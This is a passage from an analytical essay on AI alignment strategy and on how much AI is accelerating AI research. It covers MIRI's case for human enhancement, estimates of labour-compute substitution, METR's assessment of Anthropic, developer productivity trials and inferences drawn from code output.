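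Einstein's judgement was less reliable than that example suggests. In 1936 he submitted a paper arguing from his own theory that gravitational waves do not exist. During routine peer review, the physicist Howard Robertson found a mistake in it, and Einstein eventually reversed the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why people would need to go beyond Einstein. But nobody has observed a mind at that level, so we can only guess that its judgement would be good.

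A reader of MIRI's strategy gave another example of brilliant people failing together. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the main ideas of special relativity before Einstein, but they never took the last step because they were too attached to older ideas of space and time. The reader concluded that alignment needs more people who start from different assumptions, and thought that a solution within ten years was possible without enhancing anyone.

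How well numbers can replace ability depends on whether groups search independently. Ten groups are as good as a tenfold rise in h only if they do. If they all share the assumption that blocks the discovery, they will all fail. Enhanced researchers could share it too, especially if the same few teachers trained them.

MIRI's own history is some evidence that people can correct themselves without a disaster. Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he believed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. After a few years of thinking about the problem, he decided that this was completely wrong and changed the institute's purpose, without having gone through a catastrophe or had his intelligence enhanced.

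The same history is a reason to be cautious about MIRI's present confidence. A reader who had argued with MIRI since 2011 recalled that it once seemed overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and thought it was now probably overconfident that others could not. If people can't yet judge alignment work reliably, they will also struggle to judge how far away a solution is.

### The time it takes to raise ability

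Even if ability is the limit, raising it takes time. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, collects research on possible methods, including selecting embryos over several rounds, editing the genes of embryos or adults, and connecting brains to computers. Readers of MIRI's strategy disagreed about how long these would take. One expected embryo selection to need decades or generations and saw no feasible way for gene editing to work within a few decades, while others thought gene editing could work in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether any of these methods will succeed.

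In the simple model, whether such a project is worthwhile depends on how far away dangerous AI is. Suppose ordinary researchers have a 0.5% chance of solving alignment each year, and a 30-year enhancement programme would raise this to 5%. If dangerous AI is 50 years away, the programme increases the chance of solving it in time from 22% to 69%. If dangerous AI is 30 years away or less, the programme makes no difference.

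Hiring would be quicker than enhancement. Ten times as many ordinary researchers, all searching independently from the start, would have a 92% chance of finding the right answer within 50 years. Someone who prefers enhancement has to think that so many independent researchers can't be found, that ordinary researchers have almost no chance of finding the answer, or that they wouldn't recognise it if they did.

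Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on AI systems to supply the missing ability. They say that an AI clever enough to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that people who can't judge alignment work couldn't check its answer. They trust enhanced people more because such people would have ordinary human brains and motives.

One reader who discussed the strategy with MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested starting work on uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer) before any halt to AI development, so that trained researchers would be ready to make the most of the halt if it turned out to be short. Yudkowsky and Soares put the halt first. They say that even many enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, and could not win a race against AI companies that finished in six years. If enhancement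 begins with embryos, the oldest of those researchers would be about five years old by then.

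## Can more thinking make up for fewer experiments?

AI could soon increase companies' research labour far more than their supply of chips. How useful that labour would be depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Forecasters have mostly relied on comparisons with other industries or on intuition, but there is now some evidence from AI companies. One source is how they divided spending between staff and compute as chips became cheaper. Another is an outside assessment of how much faster one of them is improving its models now that AI does part of the work.

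### What companies bought as chips became cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company tries to get its research done as cheaply as possible. When compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, such a company will use more compute per employee. It will switch a lot if compute easily replaces people, and not at all if research needs the two in fixed proportions. With the CES function, the cheapest mix satisfies this equation:

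ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the average wage, r is the price of a unit of compute, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per employee rises by a factor of 2^σ, which is 1.4 when σ is 0.5 and 4 when σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database and chip prices from rental rates, adjusted for the chips' speed. They took wages from company accounts where possible and otherwise estimated them from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They had 27 yearly observations in total. They compared each company with itself over time and estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

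They then tried a second version, in which the input is not the amount of compute but the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x × K/T

T is the compute used to train the company's main models, and x is how many times smaller a run can be and still be informative enough. If a run a thousandth of the size is enough, x is 1,000. In this version, σ is estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the margin of error includes zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without also adding experiments of this kind.

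The two versions give opposite answers because they imply different prices. Suppose chips become 10 times cheaper while the largest training runs become 1,000 times bigger. A unit of compute then costs a tenth as much, but an experiment at a fixed fraction of the largest size costs 100 times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they were buying raw compute, they were shifting their spending toward something that was getting cheaper, as people do when one thing can replace another. If they were buying experiments near the largest scale, they were shifting it toward something that was getting much more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

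Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with experiments near the largest scale |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

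They describe the results as similar throughout, but 0.89 is slightly below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes. The evidence that labour easily replaces compute therefore depends partly on how chips are priced.

The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. The companies don't publish them, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's final training runs that year used only about a tenth of its R&D compute, which suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed the same, because it only changes the constant in the equation, but both estimates could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

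The second estimate is especially open to doubt. A fixed ratio means the number of large experiments never changed in the data, although that number is supposed to be one of the inputs. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the second version fits the data almost perfectly. However, if raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but the change was very large.

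### How large an experiment has to be

To choose between the two versions, we need to know whether the smallest experiment that is useful for learning about the largest models grows as those models do. If its size stays fixed, raw compute is the right measure. If it grows in proportion to the largest models, the second version is closer to the truth. It could also grow, but more slowly than the models. If the largest models grew 100-fold and the smallest useful experiment grew tenfold, the same chips could run a tenth as many useful experiments, rather than the hundredth that the second version implies.

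Small models are only sometimes a reliable guide to large ones. Researchers could see the Transformer's advantage in tiny models, but OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion from small models about how to divide compute between model size and data.

Better thinking might change x. Whitfill and Wu point out that x doesn't affect their conclusions if it is fixed, for instance because AI systems are no better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. But suppose AI systems could learn from a run a thousandth of the full size what people need a run a hundredth of the full size to learn. The same chips would then support ten times as many useful experiments. This would take better researchers, and more ordinary ones might not be enough.

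The value of σ determines whether better software alone could keep speeding up AI progress indefinitely. In the standard formula, λ is the allowance for duplicated work, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and γ is the weight on compute. Whitfill and Wu's conditions are as follows.

| Labour and compute are | Progress keeps accelerating without more chips if |
|---|---|
| Complements (σ below 1) | β is below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |
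| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | (1−γ) × λ is greater than β |
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β |

They consider the condition for complements implausible because, if it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. A temporary burst of progress is still possible with complements.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, before AI systems did much research. METR has since studied Anthropic, where they do. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

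On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

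This was faster than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also notes that the unreleased models are an important part of the evidence, because with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and had otherwise continued at the same rate.

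METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI systems still cannot independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". So METR mostly observed people working with AI, not a company with millions of independent AI researchers.

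*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year and, in particular, expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments. This is weaker evidence against the compute limit than it may seem, because Anthropic keeps buying chips. Buying more chips can prevent a shortage for a year even if labour is a poor substitute for experiments.

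METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so readers can't check it. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

METR took no payment from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member declined a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

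METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Anthropic has a related threshold for a doubling of progress because of AI. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met this second threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

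### Whether AI or extra chips deserve the credit

Tadepalli, who puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for research. The argument uses Greenblatt's weights:

progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. With the same compute, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1. But each chip is now more valuable, and if the company can buy chips at a constant price, it should keep buying until compute has also grown fourfold. That speeds up progress by another factor of 4^0.45, or 1.9, making it four times as fast overall. Measured in logarithms, AI accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

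Tadepalli applies this split to METR's figure of 80%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), which summarises the argument, AI then accounts for 44% of the acceleration and extra compute for 36%, while 20% remains unexplained. Some of METR's interviews support the idea that compute had become more valuable. One employee said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" to see what works. Another said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute still were.

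The calculation assumes that extra compute doesn't get more expensive as a company uses more of it. Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false, since the extra compute has to come from scarce chips or be diverted from training models and serving customers. A company facing rising costs would buy less compute, so AI would deserve more of the credit. Barlark reports that AI's part of the split would rise from 55% to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute use. But in the same formula, a rise of more than about 15% with each doubling would put AI's share of the whole acceleration above 50% and contradict the claim that it is below half.

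The exponents are also open to question. Anthropic's 2025 spending suggests a weight of at least 59% on compute and therefore at most 41% on labour, which would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to 33% or less. Different assumptions could thus strengthen or weaken Tadepalli's conclusion.

It also requires that R&D compute grew faster than before. Epoch AI put Anthropic's R&D spending on compute at $4.1 billion in 2025, and the company's filing implies more than $5.9 billion for the first half of 2026. That is roughly fourfold growth a year, about the same as the long-term growth in Anthropic's total spending on compute. These figures are too rough to show whether growth sped up, because chip prices change and there is no comparable R&D figure for earlier years.

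METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by AI's share. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, it is reasonable to credit AI with both the productivity gain and the chips, since Anthropic would have had neither without AI. But someone who wants to know what would happen if a government capped R&D compute should count the chips separately, which makes AI's share smaller. Tadepalli is interested in that case, so the smaller share is the right one to use there.

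### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's estimate of doubled progress to infer how much help researchers must be getting. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress in AI comes from both better software and more training compute. Since METR found no faster growth in training compute, software must account for the whole acceleration. If software normally supplies half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two thirds. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes by using a range of 2 to 3.

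Cotra next assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute have equal weights. Output then rises with the square root of labour, so Cotra squares the range and gets a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help every month to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that the uplift is now about 10.

This is a serial uplift, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring more people, no matter how many. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which agrees with the calculation, though such self-reports may be too high.

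The table gives the labour uplift needed before ideas get any harder to find, and shows how much the middle step depends on its assumptions.

| Assumption about labour and compute | Software 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow by the same factor | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Greenblatt's exponents, no extra compute | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Equal weights, no extra compute (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
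| Labour has a weight of one third, no extra compute | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Complements with σ = 0.71, equal weights, no extra compute | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |
| Complements with σ = 0.5, equal weights, no extra compute | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The top row shows the situation Tadepalli describes, in which Anthropic expanded its R&D compute as much as AI expanded its labour. Its researchers would then need an uplift of only 2 to 3 at this step, much less than Cotra's 4 to 9. The bottom row assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old path. If it did, and software really improved more than twice as fast, labour must substitute for compute more easily than a σ of 0.5 allows. We can't conclude that without knowing how much compute Anthropic's researchers had.

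Allowing for ideas getting harder to find is just as important. Suppose that software efficiency normally triples every year, that each tripling requires three times as much research input as the last, and that nobody duplicates anyone else's work. If a company's software improves 2.5 times as fast as normal, after three months it will be about 1.5 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. To keep up that pace, the company needs about 3.8 times the normal research input. With equal weights and no extra compute, that takes about 14 times the labour, which is close to Cotra's guess.

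After a full year at that speed, however, it would need about 170 times the labour, far more than anyone at Anthropic reports. Cotra's figure therefore fits a few months of acceleration by AI better than a full year. If progress was this fast for the whole year, either something besides labour helped or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than in this example. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 fits the first explanation.

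### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation of these results leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues had reached a less dramatic conclusion in September, because their estimate of a 9% gain per index point falls short of the 15% at which progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. The threshold comes from a condition with three parts:

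(gA / gR) × e × 6.5 > 1

The first part is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (gA) divided by the growth rate of research inputs (gR). The second part, e, is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last part is the rise in the index when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, which is about 0.065 points.

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so the first part is 1. The condition then holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that value, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI just capable enough to raise research effort by 1%, which produces another 1% improvement.

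To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear productivity gain, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is probably too high, and researchers' productivity is only one part of research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, a fourfold productivity gain raises research effort by only about 5% per point.

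But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 3 to 10 times a year, even though they measure roughly the same thing, and Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, now that companies run so many AI agents.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Yearly growth in research inputs | Threshold for each index point |
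|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |
| 10 times | 5 times | 11% |

A return of 9% is enough in the middle case but too low in the other four. The calculation is more useful as a guide to what companies should measure than as evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun.

It doesn't conflict with METR's finding either. Progress at Anthropic can double while the company is still adding people and chips, even if progress would slow again without them. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, because AI helps with some parts of model training more than others. By Amdahl's law, the parts that AI can't improve then limit the overall gain.

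Google DeepMind's experience may show how little a company gains when people still have to do an essential part of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment.

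Anthropic may be further along, or the two companies' indexes may not be comparable. DeepMind's position has also become less clear since then. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called using AI to help build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

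### Data that would settle the question

Companies could answer several of these questions from their own records. To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, they would need to list the experiments behind each important improvement and record the size of each run as a fraction of the largest model at the time. If that fraction has shrunk steadily as models grew, small experiments are still good enough and raw compute is the better measure. If it has stayed the same, companies need larger experiments as models grow.

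Settling the dispute between METR and Tadepalli would require monthly figures for R&D compute since 2024, split between experiments, AI agents and final training runs. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how they allocate compute, and it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data. It has published a snapshot of its own allocation, but one snapshot can't show whether research compute began growing faster when AI began to help.

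Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, measured at several scales, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. They want to know what share of technical advances AI produces. Existing studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, so they don't show how much research improves as AI becomes more capable. A trial that gave similar teams models of different strengths would measure this directly.

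The most useful trial would adopt their proposal to give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, and would also limit the size of some teams' experiments. The company would then test every team's best ideas in a full-sized model. If teams with many AI researchers and only small experiments did as well as teams with fewer researchers and large experiments, more thinking would have made up for the missing compute.

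## How much better tools speed up researchers

Cotra's calculation implied that AI now gives Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 10, and the company's staff informally report about 12. But people can be badly wrong about how much a tool helps them. In early 2025, METR timed experienced programmers working with and without AI, and found that they were slower with it but believed they had been faster.

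### Why a faster task is not an equally faster project

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman applies Amdahl's law to a project in which reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

Using the tool also takes time. Suppose a researcher needs four hours to write a program by hand, and an AI system can write it in ten minutes. The researcher spends half an hour explaining what the program should do and an hour checking the result. One time in three, the result is unusable and the researcher has to write the program by hand. The job then takes three hours on average, a quarter less than without AI. If the result is unusable two times in three, the job takes longer with AI than without it.

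Researchers may spend any time they save on the slower parts of the project, which helps, or on extra work that nobody would have thought worth doing before.

### A trial with experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of open-source projects. On average, a developer had worked on their project for five years and the project had more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had defined the tasks in advance, they could not make AI look better by splitting work into smaller pieces or writing longer programs.

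METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table gives the effect of AI on the time a task took, with 95% confidence intervals for the measurements.

| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
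| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured, early 2025 | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| Measured from August 2025, original developers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Measured from August 2025, new developers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

The developers in the first trial predicted fairly well which tasks would take long. They misjudged only how AI would affect the time, and their estimates of that effect were little more accurate after they had finished the tasks.

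Screen recordings show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They spent a larger share instructing the AI, waiting for it (4% of their time), checking and cleaning up its output (9%), and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI also slowed them more on tasks they knew well, where they had less to learn from it and it had no access to knowledge they had never written down.

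The developers didn't have to use AI when it was allowed, so it could slow them down only if they misjudged it or had some other reason to use it. Becker and colleagues found evidence of misjudgement. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably accept working more slowly for that reason.

Sixteen people working on code they knew very well are a small and unusual sample, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The 19% figure is adjusted because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But the effect people believed AI had on their speed differed from the measured effect by about 40 percentage points, which matters for every estimate that relies on asking people.

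### Why the second trial is hard to read

The newer tools seem to have helped, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) thinks the true gain is probably larger than the measured one, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid being randomly assigned to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

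Leaving even a few such tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each by hand and nine hours each with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, or by about 25%. Without the tenth task, the measured saving is only 10%.

Other problems made the data unreliable. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, so they could not say how long any one task had taken. One developer never completed the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

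In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that recent models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The developers' reluctance shows that they value the tools, but it is weaker evidence that the tools make them faster, since the developers in the first trial valued them too.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

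These answers can all be right, because people choose different tasks when some tasks become faster. A researcher might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on the main project, doing work that would have taken 60 hours by hand, and the other ten having AI build interactive charts that would also have taken 60 hours. The researcher then does 120 hours' work in 40, so the speed gain is three. But without AI the researcher would never have built the charts and would have spent all 40 hours on the project. If the charts are worth almost nothing, the gain in value is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5.

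Value is the better measure for estimating how much AI speeds up research, but it is harder to judge. METR asked respondents how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would have had to hire instead. The first question is about serial uplift and the second about parallel uplift, so the second answer should be larger. If λ is 3/4, a serial uplift of 2 is equivalent to about two and a half copies. METR found no clear difference of this kind, which suggests that respondents were giving a general impression more than calculating their answers.

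METR gives further reasons to doubt the reported gains. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

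Respondents also thought, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The developers in the first trial, which began around then, thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. If people still overestimate by that much, a reported gain of 2 times is really about 1.3 times, and a reported gain of 1.4 times is a small loss. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same, and people who have used AI for longer may judge its effect more accurately.

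### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Programmers can often find out within minutes whether their code works, but many scientists can't test a hypothesis that quickly. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. This average covers only the scientists who reported saving time overall, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

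Seven hours is a modest gain by the standards of METR's survey. Someone who works 45 hours a week and saves seven does what would otherwise take 52 hours, about 16% more. Time spent checking AI output may reduce that gain. Codreanu told Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall notes that the survey used online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

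About 44% of the scientists said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

When a laboratory already has as many ideas as it can test, more ideas lead to more discoveries only if its researchers have the taste to pick the promising ones, or a tool that can do it for them. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and one in ten is right. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses from ten to 20 a year and the laboratory picks which to test at random, it still makes one discovery a year on average, and its backlog grows by ten. If it could tell which ten were the most promising, it might make two.

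Codreanu is hopeful that AI can help rank hypotheses, but told Annelies Gamble that the study did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them towards safer projects. Extra hypotheses would be less valuable if most of them were obvious.

The work needed to check an AI's answer depends on the field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist who wants to check a predicted protein function has to run the experiment by making the protein and testing it. Scenarios in Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions, reflect this difference. They are calculated from assumptions and are not forecasts. With present AI, research output in statistics and computer science might double. If AI took over every step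 that is not physical, that output might rise 15- or 16-fold, but laboratory work would limit the gains in biology and chemistry.

AI research is on the fortunate side of this divide, since its experiments run on computers, although they often have to wait for chips.

Scientists also use AI more for some tasks than others. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes, and they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

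### What eight times as much code implies

None of these studies used data from inside a leading AI company. In July 2026 Kwa tried to infer how much AI tools sped up researchers at Anthropic from the amount of code merged there (accepted into the shared code). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. By May Claude was writing more than 80% of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

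Kwa treats a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas combination of code and everything else, such as thinking and talking to colleagues. If AI helps only with code, then:

U = M^β

U is the serial researcher uplift, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. This β is unrelated to ideas getting harder to find. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

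Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily code can replace other work, so Kwa also tried the CES function. Let g be the number of times more code a researcher produces per hour of coding, and σ the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work. If researchers divide their time in the best possible way:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Anthropic published M but not g. For each value of σ, Kwa found the g that would produce eight times as much code, then used it to calculate the uplift.

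| σ between code and other work | Code per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who can code faster will spend less time coding. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made them enormously faster at it, which would also have freed most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

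This works so well partly by luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when M is close to e², or about 7.4. If code output had risen 64-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.8 with σ at 0.5 and 17 with σ at 2.

The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people had told him were reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The Cobb-Douglas uplift is exactly 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 1.7 if they spent a quarter.

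### Objections to the calculation

AI may help less with the code that matters most. Kwa allows for this by assuming that the speedup on critical code is only the cube root of the speedup on routine code, so if AI made routine coding 27 times faster, it would make critical coding 3 times faster. With plausible proportions of each, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI-written code may also be wordier. In METR's first trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's uplift to about 2. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and newer models do not seem much wordier, yet output rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two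 quarters.

Much of the extra code may be barely useful, like the charts in the earlier example. Kwa's colleagues have had AI build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, which nobody would have made by hand. The CES function partly allows for this, because it gives extra code less value when other work is scarce. But modest discounts add up. If AI code is one and a half times as wordy and half of it is worthless, the real increase is 2.7-fold and the uplift is only 1.6.

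Epoch AI's measure accounts for wordy code but not for how useful the code is. Epoch asked AI models how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce changes that engineers had merged into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days.

The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time well. Some may code too much because it has become fun. Suppose code and other work combine as in the Cobb-Douglas function, so that researchers should still spend half their time coding, but they spend 80%. They then produce eight times as much code and 0.4 times as much of everything else, so the uplift is the square root of 3.2, or about 1.8. Records of how researchers spend their time would help to test the assumption but would not be enough alone, because a large shift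 towards coding is sensible if code is a good substitute for other work.

Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The uplift could be higher if AI also helps with other work. A gain of 1.3 times in that other work would raise the simple estimate from 2.83 to 3.2.

An uplift of 10 is much harder to reach, because with code output at eight times its old level, researchers would also have to do 12.5 times as much of everything else. Code output has probably risen since the spring, so Cotra's figure for the autumn is not impossible. But Kwa's figure is within the range of 2 to 3 that Anthropic would need if its research compute had grown at the same rate as its labour. It therefore fits Cotra's explanation of the company's acceleration less well than it fits Tadepalli's, in which extra chips caused much of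 the speedup.

### When a tool is as good as extra time

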